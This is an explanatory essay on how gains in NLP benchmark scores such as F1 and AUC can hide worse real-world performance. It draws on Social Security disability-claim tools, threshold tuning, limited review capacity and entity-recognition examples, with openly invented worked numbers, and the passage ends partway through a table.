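# When Better Benchmark Scores Hide Worse Performance in Deployed Language Systems

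## What benchmark scores measure and what applications need

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that works on human language. NLP systems search documents, extract facts from them, translate, summarise and answer questions. Researchers usually compare these systems by a benchmark metric, a standard score computed by checking a model's outputs against reference answers on a fixed test set. Organisations deploy the systems to improve their own work. A clinic wants its doctors to finish their notes sooner, and a benefits office wants its existing staff to decide more claims correctly. Developers often take a higher score as a sign that this work will improve too. That inference is reasonable but not safe, because a score can rise while the work takes longer, costs more or leads to worse decisions.

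The US Social Security Administration (SSA), for example, receives two to three million new disability applications a year, and an adjudicator may have to read hundreds or even thousands of pages of medical records for a single applicant (Desmet, Porcino et al., *Development of Natural Language Processing Tools*, 2020). Desmet, Porcino and their colleagues at the National Institutes of Health built models to find the relevant passages in such records.

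### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Suppose a claimant's file has 1,000 pages, 100 of which matter to the decision, and a model flags 120 pages for the adjudicator to read. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Page matters | Page does not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the page | 80 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 120 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 (false negatives) | 860 (true negatives) | 880 |
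| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are right, here 80/120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of right items that the model flags, here 80/100, or 0.80. Either one is easy to get on its own, as Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, point out: a search system that returns only the document it ranks as most likely to be relevant will usually have high precision, and one that returns the entire collection has perfect recall. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

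F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the file above, F1 is 0.73. F1 is a harmonic mean, which lies nearer to the lower of its two inputs, so a system cannot score well if either precision or recall is low. In the general formula, (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), a β above 1 puts more weight on recall. F1 sets β to 1, which weights the two equally even though users' needs differ. Resnik and Lin contrast a person searching the web for gardening tips, who doesn't need every article and doesn't want irrelevant ones, with a lawyer whose argument can fail because of one overlooked ruling.

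Models with the same F1 can create very different workloads, so F1 alone can't help an office choose between them. A cautious model that flags 65 pages, 60 of them relevant, also scores 0.73 on this file, and so does a liberal one that flags 164 pages, 96 of them relevant. The cautious model leaves out 40 relevant pages, which the adjudicator never sees, while the liberal model leaves out only 4 but gives the adjudicator 99 more pages to read.

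Many models give each item a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose an operating threshold, the score above which the system acts on an item, for example by sending it to a reviewer. AUC evaluates the scores without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the share of irrelevant items that the system wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with a tie counting as half. The file above contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.95 means that the relevant page scores higher in 85,500 of them, counting ties the same way. AUC therefore depends on the whole ranking, while an office uses one threshold at a time.

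Researchers have good reasons to like these scores. A program can recompute F1 after every change to a model and get the same answer for the same outputs, and laboratories that use the same test set can compare results. The alternative is to ask people, which according to Resnik and Lin means recruiting, scheduling and training subjects, often dozens of them, who then disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves.

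Scoring systems is cheap only once an answer key exists. Karen Spärck Jones, a Cambridge researcher on information retrieval, stressed in her talk *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation* that any answer data is likely to be expensive to create. Shared test collections spread that cost across many teams. The US government sponsored a series of evaluations called the Text Retrieval Conferences from the early 1990s. About twenty teams took part in the first and about fifty in the sixth.

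### A model inside a process

A deployed language model is one step in a process that also includes people, queues and later steps. The SSA, for example, decides a disability claim in up to five stages. Staff check financial eligibility, then the severity of the impairment, then a list of medical criteria. Applicants who meet those criteria receive benefits. For the rest, the adjudicator asks whether the person can still do their current work, and then whether they can do any work. Desmet and colleagues built models that look for evidence about physical functioning, which is relevant mainly to those last two questions. Even a very good model of this kind can save little time on a claim that the agency settles earlier.

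Another of the agency's tools, Insight, is a web application that analyses the free text of disability decisions and alerts adjudicators to possible quality problems, so that they can fix them before the case reaches the next reviewer or the claimant (Social Security Administration, 2024). Each alert takes some of the adjudicator's attention immediately, whether or not it is right, while any benefit comes later and to someone else. The size of that benefit depends on facts that no test set of decisions contains, such as how long an alert takes to check and whether the next reviewer would have caught the mistake anyway.

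Process efficiency is the amount of useful work completed for the time, labour or money the whole process consumes. A model that runs twice as fast can easily make the process less efficient if it also sends reviewers twice as many false alarms. Cases that an office closes quickly but decides wrongly do not count as useful work.

In 1994 Spärck Jones, in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, used "setup" to mean a computer system together with the people involved with it, and advised evaluators to distinguish effectiveness, efficiency and acceptability to users. Her example was an imaginary program that teaches architecture students to design houses. She proposed judging the setup by how long students took to reach an acceptable plan, one that broke no planning regulations and had no obvious faults such as a room without a door.

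Her measure is an application metric, meaning that it measures what the deployed system is for. Other examples are minutes per case, documents needing correction and correct decisions. Agencies already publish some figures of this kind. According to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026), the SSA reported that outstanding disability claims had fallen from 1.27 million to 830,000 in 20 months, and that the average time to process an initial claim had dropped by almost 45 days since January 2025. The agency credited recent upgrades to its process. These totals depend on staffing, rules and the number of applicants, so on their own they cannot show how much any one model contributed.

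Organisations that pay for efficiency do not always measure it. The SSA spent $13 million on a contract with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to make its disability programmes more efficient and accurate. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reported in *Contract with Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory* (2025) that the agency had put two of the ten deliverables into use and had no metrics to tell whether either had helped. Neither was a language model. One was an analysis of how cases move between staff. It showed that most delays occurred in early phases such as case preparation and evidence gathering, so the agency shifted its attention there and believed that productivity had improved as a result. When the auditors recommended that it establish metrics, the agency declined, saying that the hearings backlog had gone and that a retrospective analysis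 would be a poor use of resources.

### Intrinsic, extrinsic and impact evaluation

Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993) reviewed the field's evaluation methods in *Evaluating natural language processing systems* and concluded that these methods took too little account of the tasks and settings in which systems work. The book that followed from that report supplied the standard distinction between intrinsic criteria, which relate to a system's own objective, and extrinsic criteria, which relate to its function in serving the purpose of the larger setup. For a translation program, the quality of the translation is an intrinsic criterion, and how easily human editors can repair it is an extrinsic one.

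Whether a measure is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on the system being evaluated. When Spärck Jones and Galliers treated a translation program and its editors as one system, they counted the speed of producing a finished translation as intrinsic and the translation's value to a reader, such as for scanning foreign literature, as extrinsic. Anyone who reports an "extrinsic" result therefore needs to say which system it is extrinsic to. In most NLP writing, that system is the model or one of its components. Intrinsic evaluation judges a component by its own outputs, and extrinsic evaluation judges it by its effect on a larger task, often in a test setting.

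Resnik and Lin follow this path with a search engine component that breaks sentences into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Edison, patented, bulbs). An intrinsic evaluation compares the triples with an answer key and computes an F-score. For an extrinsic evaluation, researchers replace or remove the component and score the search engine's answers to users' questions. They can also have people use the engine to find answers in a laboratory, and record how long they take and how satisfied they are. To go further, researchers have to deploy the engine and observe its use, which means giving up experimental control and easy replication.

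*We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (Reiter, 2026) defines impact evaluation as deploying a system and measuring changes in key performance indicators in real-world use. Two studies by Francesco Moramarco, the earlier one with colleagues, illustrate how this differs from an extrinsic test in setting, even when the measure is the same. Both measured the time doctors spent correcting software-drafted summaries of medical consultations. In the extrinsic study, the doctors listened to mock consultations between a clinician and an actor and corrected summaries from several models. In the impact study, they used a single system with their own patients and corrected its summaries during or just after the appointment, as part of a normal working day. Reiter estimates that about one in a thousand papers in the field's main archive contains an impact evaluation.

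### The claim that a better score can hide a loss

In *Translational NLP*, Newman-Griffis, Lehman and colleagues (2021) propose research on how basic advances in language processing reach practical use. They include an eight-item checklist for anyone taking a method into an application. Under "Evaluation", they write that improvements on standard metrics, such as a higher AUC, "may even obscure degradations in application-relevant performance measures", such as lower process efficiency. This claim is much stronger than the common complaint that benchmarks are incomplete, because it means that a system's benchmark score can rise while its performance in use gets worse, and that the higher score can hide the decline.

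Newman-Griffis and colleagues give no data, citation or worked example for their statement about AUC and process efficiency. They support the broader point that standard metrics may not reflect the goals and needs of applications by citing Friedman and Hripcsak (1998), an article on evaluating language processors.

Their own case study, the SSA disability work, does not fill the gap, although it is well suited to do so. By their account, the agency's overall priorities were efficiency and accuracy. They list F1 and accuracy as its evaluation measures, plus retrieval metrics for prototypes, and acknowledge that the studies in this line of work did not explore evaluation systematically. Desmet and colleagues report the same kind of figure for models that find statements about mobility in physical therapy notes. Two models reached F1 scores of 82% and 78%. A third, designed for high recall,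 consistently found over 90% of the relevant words, but its additional false positives made a later review necessary. Recall and F1 do not measure whether the extra evidence helps an adjudicator enough to justify the extra review, which is the question of process efficiency.

Newman-Griffis and colleagues advise researchers to work with subject experts to find or develop metrics that capture both how well the language system performs and what it contributes to the application's goal. For a system that helps diagnose patients from mixed clinical records, they pair F1 with patient outcomes. For one that compares medical observations with government treatment and billing guidelines, they pair F1 with billing rates. The pairing is sensible, but they don't say what a team should do when the two measures conflict.

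Evidence for the claim has to come from other work, and much of what people cite supports something weaker. A *level gap* is a high benchmark score alongside a poor application result, with no comparison over time or between models. For example, a page-flagging model has an F1 of 0.95, but adjudicators who use it still need a full day per file. Without the model, they might have needed two days.

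A *flat result* is a benchmark gain with no measurable change in the application, as when F1 rises from 0.85 to 0.90 but the time per file stays the same. Spärck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, gave a reason to expect such results. She argued that evaluations of speech recognition rest on a hidden assumption that doing better on a subtask improves performance on the whole task. In searching recorded speech, once the transcripts are fairly good, the search method matters far more than further improvement in transcription. Effort spent on raising the score is then wasted, though the new model leaves nobody worse off. A flat result may also mean only that the study was too small to detect a change in either direction.

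A *reversal* is a benchmark gain alongside a loss in the application. For example, a new model raises AUC from 0.90 to 0.93, but the time per correctly decided claim rises from 200 minutes to 220. Only a reversal establishes the strong claim. To demonstrate one, a researcher needs the benchmark score and application metric for both models, and some assurance that nothing else in the process changed. A single sound case would be enough for the claim as Newman-Griffis and colleagues worded it, since they wrote only that gains "may" obscure losses. How often reversals happen is a separate question that is harder to answer.

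## Mathematical arguments: costs, thresholds and limited capacity

Arithmetic is enough to determine whether a reversal is possible. The main examples here illustrate the fairly ordinary conditions that produce one, but they use invented numbers, so they cannot show how often reversals happen.

### A higher F1 and a larger bill

An office receives 10,000 messages, of which 500 are relevant. A model flags some of them, and staff spend 3 minutes reviewing each flagged message. For each relevant message the model misses, staff later spend 30 minutes tracing it and repairing the damage. The office then replaces its model with a more selective one.

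| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant messages flagged (TP) | 400 | 350 |
| Irrelevant messages flagged (FP) | 100 | 20 |
| Relevant messages missed (FN) | 100 | 150 |
| F1 | 0.800 | 0.805 |
| Minutes spent on reviews | 1,500 | 1,110 |
| Minutes lost to misses | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Total minutes | 4,500 | 5,610 |

F1 rises, but the work grows by a quarter, or 18.5 hours. Accuracy, the share of all messages the model sorts correctly, also rises, from 98.0% to 98.3%, because total errors fall from 200 to 170.

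To see why, it helps to write F1 in terms of counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If a model misses one more relevant message, its F1 stays the same only if it also produces (2 − F1)/F1 fewer false alarms, which is 1.5 at an F1 of 0.800. A model that misses 50 more relevant messages therefore needs 75 fewer false alarms to keep the same score. The new model produced 80 fewer, so its score rose slightly.

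The trade-off between misses and false alarms is very different for the office. An extra miss loses the office 30 minutes but saves a 3-minute review, a net loss of 27 minutes, while a false alarm wastes 3 minutes. One miss is therefore as bad as nine false alarms. To break even on 50 extra misses, the new model would have had to remove 450 false alarms, but the old model produced only 100.

Starting from the old model, any change that removes more than 1.5 but fewer than 9 false alarms per extra miss raises both F1 and the total time the office loses to errors. If each missed message had taken up less than 7.8 minutes, the new model would have saved the office time, and its higher F1 would have correctly indicated an improvement.

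The rate at which F1 trades misses for false alarms also changes with the score itself. At an F1 of 0.5, one more miss lowers the score as much as 3 more false alarms do, while at 0.9 it is equivalent to about 1.2. Vickers, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP*, argue for a related reason that F1 is a poor way to rank models, since its weighting of precision and recall depends on the model under test. They also note that GLUE, a popular set of nine language tasks, uses accuracy or F1 for seven of them. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) warns against comparing F-scores across datasets with different shares of relevant items, because the weight on each type of error changes with those shares.

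A larger β helps only partly. Setting β to about 2.6 would make the F-score's exchange rate match the office's nine to one for the old model, whose precision and recall are both 0.80, but not for a model with a different F-score.

### Thresholds tuned for F1

The same conflict arises within a single model when developers choose its operating threshold by maximising F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if a model's probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the maximum F1. Calibrated means that, for example, 30% of the messages given a probability of 0.3 are relevant.

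F1 is twice the number of relevant messages flagged, divided by the number of relevant messages plus the number of flagged ones. Flagging one more message, with probability s of being relevant, adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so the score improves only if 2s is greater than the current F1. A developer who flags messages in descending order of probability should therefore stop when s falls to half of F1. If the best achievable F1 is 0.80, the threshold is 0.40.

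That calculation does not include costs. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) give the rule for minimising cost with calibrated scores: the threshold should equal the cost of acting divided by the loss from a miss. For the office, that is 3/30, or 0.10. Ignoring a message with a probability of 0.2 loses 6 minutes on average, and reviewing it takes 3, so staff should review it. A system tuned for F1 leaves out this message and every other message with a probability between 0.10 and 0.40. The two thresholds would agree only if the loss from a miss were 7.5 minutes.

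Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold that maximizes it cannot exceed 0.5. That is too low when a wrong flag does more harm than a miss, as when a program automatically deletes suspected spam. Minimizing expected harm then requires a threshold above 0.5, however good the model is.

When a system is tuned for F1, upgrading its model can make it stricter even though the office's costs have not changed. If an upgrade raises the model's best F1 from 0.60 to 0.80, the tuned threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The threshold can also change with the day's messages. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a system that maximises F1 flags an item with a probability of 0.1 if that is the highest in the batch. It does not flag the same item in a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, because the threshold is then about one third.

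Lipton and colleagues showed that if a model has learned nothing and gives every item the same probability, flagging everything maximises expected F1. If the office's model gave each of the 10,000 messages a 5% chance, flagging none would score an F1 of 0 and cost 15,000 minutes in misses. Flagging all of them would raise F1 to 0.095 but double the cost to 30,000 minutes in reviews, this time because of too many flags.

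This can happen in practice when a system assigns many rare labels. Lipton and colleagues looked at tagging biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 subject terms, where developers may average F1 over all the terms. If a model loses the features that predict a rare term, tuning for that average makes it apply the term frequently. This is hard to see in the average, because a model that can't predict a rare term scores close to zero on it whether it applies the term to every article or to none.

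### AUC when a team can read only so much

None of this applies directly to AUC, which involves no threshold. Its weakness is that correct ordering raises the score even in parts of the ranking that nobody will read.

Suppose a team has time to read 100 documents a day from the top of a ranking of 1,000, of which 100 are relevant. Model A puts 60 relevant documents in its top 100 and the other 40 among the remaining 900. Model B puts 40 in its top 100 and the other 60 in the next 300. If the order within each block is random, a relevant document outranks an irrelevant one in an average of 70,000 of the 90,000 possible pairs under model A, an AUC of 0.778, and in 78,000 under model B, an AUC of 0.867.

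A team that replaces A with B because B's AUC is 0.089 higher finds 40 relevant documents that day instead of 60, a third fewer.

B's higher AUC comes from how it ranks documents that the team never reads. Moving a relevant document from position 700 to position 250 puts it ahead of hundreds of irrelevant ones, which raises AUC, but the team still stops at 100. Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2025) show in *Partial VOROS* how to draw such a limit as a line on the ROC plot. A team that reads 100 documents can read at most 100 of the 900 irrelevant ones, so its false positive rate can't exceed about 0.11, but AUC also includes the other 89% of the horizontal axis.

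On the plot, the curve for A is higher until the two curves cross at about 229 documents, and B is higher after that.

| Documents read | Relevant found with A | Relevant found with B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 200 | 64 | 60 |
| 229 | 66 | 66 |
| 300 | 69 | 80 |
| 400 | 73 | 100 |

B is better for anyone who has to find every relevant document, such as a lawyer searching for rulings. With B, the lawyer has found them all after reading 400 documents, which takes four days. With A, the last relevant document is on average at about position 979, so the search takes nearly ten days. Work saved over sampling is a metric designed for this kind of search. Neither model is better in general, and AUC happens to favour B.

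A comparison of two real models shows that the better choice can depend on how many cases a team can review. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) compares two models that predict whether US flights will leave late, with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471. It applies their results to an imaginary team that sees a million cases a month, 1% of them positive. If the team can review 5,000 cases, the model with the higher AUC catches 562 positives and the other catches 603. At 20,000 reviews the model with the higher AUC catches more, 1,351 against 1,287, and at 100,000 it catches 252 more. If a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $100, choosing the model with the higher AUC loses the team about $4,500 a month at 5,000 reviews and saves it about $27,700 at 100,000. The models and their rankings are real, but the team, its costs and the share of positives are invented,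 and the paper presents the calculations as an illustration.

Hospitals face the same choice with early warning scores, which alert staff to patients who may be deteriorating. Ratigan and colleagues re-analysed published ROC curves for three such scores, drawn from 362,926 patient stays at seven hospitals in Connecticut. The original study had concluded that NEWS outperformed the other two, but all three curves cross. NEWS was best when staff could respond to alerts on more than 5% of cases. With less capacity, NEWS2 was best if staff demanded high precision, and the Rothman Index was best if they could tolerate more false alarms. The analysis compared the scores on patient records and did not measure what happened on the wards.

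Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, gives a reason to expect many crossings. Developers usually improve a model in small steps, so they compare models with similar curves, and one of two similar curves is unlikely to be higher everywhere. He cites a 1998 comparison by Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi in which a single classifier was best throughout on only one of ten datasets. That sample is small and old, and it includes no deployed language systems. A crossing makes a reversal possible but not certain, because the office may work on the side where the model with the higher AUC is ahead.

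### Hand's objection and the reply

In these examples, somebody knows the costs or the capacity. Researchers often use AUC because they know neither, and hope that an average over all thresholds will be a fair substitute. Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, argued that AUC computes this average differently for different models.

His argument runs as follows. If the relative cost of a false alarm and a miss is known, some threshold gives the lowest total loss. If it is unknown, an evaluator can decide how likely each cost ratio is and average the lowest losses using those weights. AUC turns out to be an average of exactly this kind in disguise. With π for the share of relevant items, and the costs of the two errors scaled to add up to 1:

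average minimum loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC)

The weights in this formula are a problem because they depend on the model being evaluated. The formula holds only if the evaluator draws thresholds from the model's own scores. Each threshold is the best one for a particular cost ratio, so the distribution of those scores determines the weight on each cost ratio.

Models A and B make this concrete. Suppose both are calibrated, so that every document in A's top 100 has a probability of 0.6, and the rest have 0.044. B's three blocks have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The weights behind the two AUCs are then:

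| Model | Weight | Relative cost of the two errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | A wasted reading costs 1.5 times as much as a miss |
| A | 90% | A miss costs 21.5 times as much as a wasted reading |
| B | 10% | A miss costs 1.5 times as much as a wasted reading |
| B | 30% | A miss costs 4 times as much as a wasted reading |
| B | 60% | A wasted reading costs nothing |

More than half of B's AUC depends on assuming that reading a document costs nothing, while none of A's does. But the cost of overlooking a document depends on the team's work, so it can't change with the model they are testing. Hand likened comparing models this way to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding that the person with the larger number is taller.

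Using the same costs for both models gives a clearer answer. Suppose the team can now read any number of documents, and a miss costs 4 times as much as a wasted reading. Reading A's top 100 wastes 40 readings and misses 40 documents, a loss of 200 units. B's best result is a loss of 300. If a miss costs 10 times as much, A loses 440 and B still loses 300, because the team reads B's top 400 and misses nothing. The losses are equal when a miss costs 6.5 times as much as a wasted reading. To choose correctly, the team only needs to know whether its own ratio is above or below 6.5, which it can't learn from the two AUCs.

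Hand proposed replacing AUC with the H measure, which averages a model's minimum loss over a range of error costs, using the same weights for every model. The default weights are highest where the two errors cost the same and fall towards the extremes. In a small set of bank customer data, two models had AUCs of 0.567 and 0.591 but H values of 0.038 and 0.035, so the measures disagreed about which was better. Both models were weak and the differences were tiny. Because H depends on assumed costs, the disagreement does not show that the bank would have lost money by relying on AUC. Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos later changed the default weights in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), so that they no longer treat the two errors symmetrically when one class is much rarer.

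Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from Hand's assumption that users always pick the best threshold. They called this overly optimistic, because users may never have heard of ROC curves and the best threshold on the validation data may not be best on new data. They instead assumed that every cost ratio is equally likely and that the user ignores costs and sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen item. Expected loss then still falls linearly as AUC rises, and the assumed costs are the same for every model. With thresholds chosen this carelessly, however, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4 when costs are adjusted for the sizes of the two classes, compared with 3/4 for the worst possible ranking.

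They also showed that H is a close variant of an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and argued that Hand's default weights were no less arbitrary than equal weights.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, accepted that AUC can be coherent, but only for a different problem. A fraud team with limited staff examines a fixed percentage of cases, starting with the highest scores, so the score threshold can reasonably differ between models. AUC then amounts to an equally weighted average over all possible capacities, as if the team were as likely to examine almost every case as almost none. They considered this weighting seldom if ever appropriate, and concluded that AUC is either incoherent or inappropriate.

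The capacity interpretation is also the easiest to check by hand. If the number of documents read is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, average recall is π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC. That gives an average of 75 relevant documents found with model A and 83 with model B. B is better for a team that has no idea how many documents it will read, but the team in the example knows it will read 100.

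This disagreement matters little for the question of reversals. Flach and colleagues' careless user, Hand's shifting costs and the random capacity all make AUC an average over many conditions. An office works under one condition or a narrow range of them, so a model with a higher AUC can still do worse there. Hand's objection raises a further problem for an evaluator with no particular office in mind, because under his assumptions even the averages are not comparable.

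### When a better score cannot hide a loss

One ROC curve *dominates* another if it is at least as high at every false positive rate. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, argue that only then can anyone call a model better without knowing the conditions of use. With TPR for recall and FPR for the false positive rate, they write the expected cost per item as:

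cost = π × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

If the new model's ROC curve dominates the old model's, then for whatever threshold the office uses with the old model, the new curve has a point with the same false positive rate and at least as much recall. The new model's cost at that point is therefore no higher. Switching to the new model's best threshold may lower the cost further and cannot raise it. This holds whatever each type of error costs and whatever share of items is relevant. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes the equivalent result for cost curves, which plot a model's lowest loss against the relative cost of the two errors. If the outer boundary of one model's ROC curve dominates another's, its cost curve is at least as good everywhere.

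If the new model dominates the old one, a team that can read only 100 documents will also find at least as many relevant ones with the new model. If it found fewer, its 100 documents would include more irrelevant ones, so the new model would have a lower true positive rate than the old model at a higher false positive rate. Since ROC curves never fall from left to right, the new curve would also be below the old one at the old model's false positive rate, which contradicts dominance.

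If an office knows roughly how it will work, the new curve only has to be higher over the range the office might use. If the curves cross within that range, Provost and Fawcett suggest keeping both models and switching between them as conditions change. The document team could use A on ordinary days and B when it has to find everything.

A new model that dominates the old one can still do worse in use if the developer chooses its threshold badly. In the office with 10,000 messages, the new model might be slightly better at both available settings, finding 350 relevant messages to the old model's 340 at 20 false alarms, and 401 to 400 at 100 false alarms. A developer who tunes each model for F1 will run the old model at 100 false alarms, where it scores 0.800 rather than 0.791, and the new model at 20, where it scores 0.805 rather than 0.801. The total time then rises from 4,500 minutes to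 5,610, as before. If the developer had chosen the setting that minimizes total time, the new model would have run at 100 false alarms and the total would have been 4,473 minutes.

Keeping the old threshold after an upgrade can also make a deployed system perform worse. An ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so if a new model's scores were exactly half the old model's, its curve and AUC would be the same, but with the threshold still at 0.5 it would flag nothing. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) makes the general point that two models can have identical curves and still differ in accuracy and F-score.

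The no-reversal result therefore needs both a curve that dominates over the range in use and a threshold set from the office's costs or capacity. It also assumes that all misses cost the same, wherever they occur, and that staff work the same way with either model. If reviewers come to trust the new model and check its flags less carefully, the formula no longer describes the office.

Finally, the curves have to hold on new data. Ratigan and colleagues selected models for predicting deaths in intensive care that had a precision of at least 0.5 on validation data. Some fell below that on test data from the same source, one of them to 0.44. A change of year can matter more. AI coding agents produced the late-flight models that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied, each by trying to improve the same starting program. All 446 programs that followed the task's data rules had a higher AUC than the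 starting program on unseen flights from the year used for tuning, but 33 of them did worse than it on flights from the following year.

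## Studies that score the same outputs in two ways

Invented workloads can show how a reversal happens. To learn whether ordinary scores mislead about real systems, researchers can score a system's existing outputs twice, once with a standard metric and once with a rule closer to what the work requires. Since the outputs are the same, a disagreement between the two scores can't come from a change in documents, users or model version. But nobody uses the outputs for anything, so the second score is still a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters because it is cheaper or faster to obtain.

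### Near misses in entity recognition

Named entity recognition means finding the names of people, places, organisations and similar things in a text and labelling each with its type. Researchers usually score it with F1, counting an entity as found only if the system gets both its boundaries and its label exactly right.

In August 2006 Chris Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected to this practice in a blog post titled *Doing Named Entity Recognition? Don't optimize for F1*. If a system overlooks the place name "Palo Alto", it has one false negative. If it marks "Awful Headache" as an organisation, it has one false positive. But if it finds "Palo Alto" and labels it an organisation, it has one of each, because the organisation is not in the answer key and the place in the key is missing from the output. Manning called each false positive or false negative a demerit. A wrong boundary,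 such as marking "Unless Karl Smith" as a person, also earns at least two demerits. Splitting the company "Smith and Newcomb and Co." into three names earns four, three for the wrong names and one for the missing company.

Manning then counted the errors of his own system on English text from a 2003 competition. It had 4,792 entities exactly right.

| Error | Usual demerits | Count |
|---|---|---|
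| Missed entity | 1 | 118 |
| Spurious entity | 1 | 120 |
| Wrong label | 2 | 472 |
| Wrong boundary | 2 | 102 |
| Wrong label and boundary | 2 | 75 |

Near misses made up 649 of the 887 errors, almost three quarters. Each counts as two demerits, which brings F1 to about 0.86. If the system had marked nothing in those 649 places, F1 would have been about 0.92, but a reader would have lost 649 mentions, most of which had the right boundaries and only the wrong label.

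No real system could identify exactly which of its outputs are near misses, so 0.92 is an upper limit. But tuning for F1 pushes a system toward leaving near misses out. Under the half-of-F1 rule from Lipton and colleagues, such a system marks an entity only if its chance of being exactly right is above about 0.43. Suppose the system is certain that a phrase contains a name, but gives its best label a 0.7 chance of being right and its best boundaries a 0.6 chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.42, so under this rule the system leaves the name out.

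Manning noted the irony that F1 encourages entity recognition systems to return fewer entities, when researchers on document search had adopted it because a system that returns nothing can score well on accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but any score that rises with both, such as their simple average, has the same fault.

Manning judged, without measuring it, that in almost any task people would prefer a near miss to a complete omission. He also pointed out that some near misses are disputes about the answer key, since "Leeds" in "the Leeds stadium" could be the city or its football team. His view is convincing when a person reads the output and can see what the system meant. It is less convincing when software copies the names straight into a database, where a person recorded as a company could do more harm than a gap. The counts therefore establish that F1 creates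 a bad incentive, but they establish that a higher score can accompany worse performance only for users who share Manning's preference.

The obvious fix is to give near misses partial credit, and readers of the post discussed earlier attempts to do so. One described the scoring in ACE, a US government evaluation programme, which matched the system's entities to the true ones in the way that gave the highest total score, then deducted points for wrong types. It still required a minimum overlap, which the commenter remembered as 90% of the characters, so an overlap of 89.9% earned nothing. Measuring overlap also ignored which words matter. For a phrase like "human interleukin-2 gene", finding only "human" is probably much worse than finding only "gene". Another commenter recalled that partial credit in an older government evaluation often came close to halving the error rate, because most errors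 qualified for it. Manning thought that most machine-learning researchers would reject any scoring system too complicated to write on a napkin.

A second group of commenters blamed the practice of scoring only a system's single best guess. They proposed that the system instead list candidate entities with probabilities. In an example from a gene-finding program, "insulin-like growth factor II gene" had a probability of 0.61, and the same phrase with "human" in front had 0.38. Someone searching the literature could then accept many false candidates to miss almost nothing, while someone building a database could keep only the most probable ones. A commenter who favoured this approach reported that some of their own models were about 10 points better on F-measure but much worse on AUC and on precision in the top 100 documents. A curator who reads only the top 100 would therefore get worse results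 from the models with the higher F-measure. The comment contains no other figures, however, so this evidence is anecdotal. Another participant replied that ranking does not solve Manning's problem, since a system trained towards a faulty score can also produce a faulty ranking.

Manning did not think the argument undermined a decade of research. Many measures, in his view, are acceptable until somebody optimises for them.

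### Correct fields and correct documents

An office that processes receipts needs the whole receipt to be right, so a score for each field can make the results look better than they are. In *Improving Applicability of Deep Learning based Token Classification models during Training*, Mehra, Prieß and Himstedt (2025) measured the difference on 7,456 German receipts from 903 issuers. They trained LayoutLM, which uses both the words on a page and their positions, to find five fields. They computed F1 for each field and the share of documents in which the model classified every relevant word correctly.

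In one test, the training and test receipts came from the same issuers. In the other, every test receipt came from an issuer not in the training data, as happens when a business takes on a new supplier.

| | Familiar issuers | Unseen issuers |
|---|---|---|
| F1, invoice number | 0.986 | – |
| F1, date | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| F1, issuer's name | 0.976 | 0.617 |
| F1, gross amount | 0.982 | 0.927 |
| F1, net amount | 0.926 | 0.785 |
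| Documents wholly correct | 79.6% | 22.5% |

With familiar issuers, no field scored below 0.926, yet one receipt in five contained an error. Part of the gap arises because a receipt is correct only if all five fields are. If each field's F1 score were its chance of being right, and errors were independent, 87% of receipts would be entirely correct. The actual figure is lower partly because F1 here counts words, and one wrong word in a field of several, such as the issuer's name, makes the whole receipt wrong.

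This is a level gap. Both kinds of score fell when the issuers were new, so the study contains no case of one rising while the other fell. Mehra and colleagues did not compare their document score with the corrections staff make in a working system. They acknowledge that problems matching labels to the scanned text lowered the results for net amounts.

The document score is also limited because it treats all errors alike. In one reported failure, the model included the words for "invoice number" in the number itself, which a clerk can fix in seconds. In another, it gave the gross amount as €1,186.20 instead of €1,411.58, and a business that missed that error could pay the wrong sum.

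An example with invented numbers shows how field accuracy can improve while handling time gets worse. An office processes 100 documents with five fields each, and replaces its model with one that makes fewer errors, but across more documents. A clerk takes 4 minutes to open a document and 1 minute to correct a field.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fields | 30 | 20 |
| Field accuracy | 94% | 96% |
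| Documents with an error | 10 | 20 |
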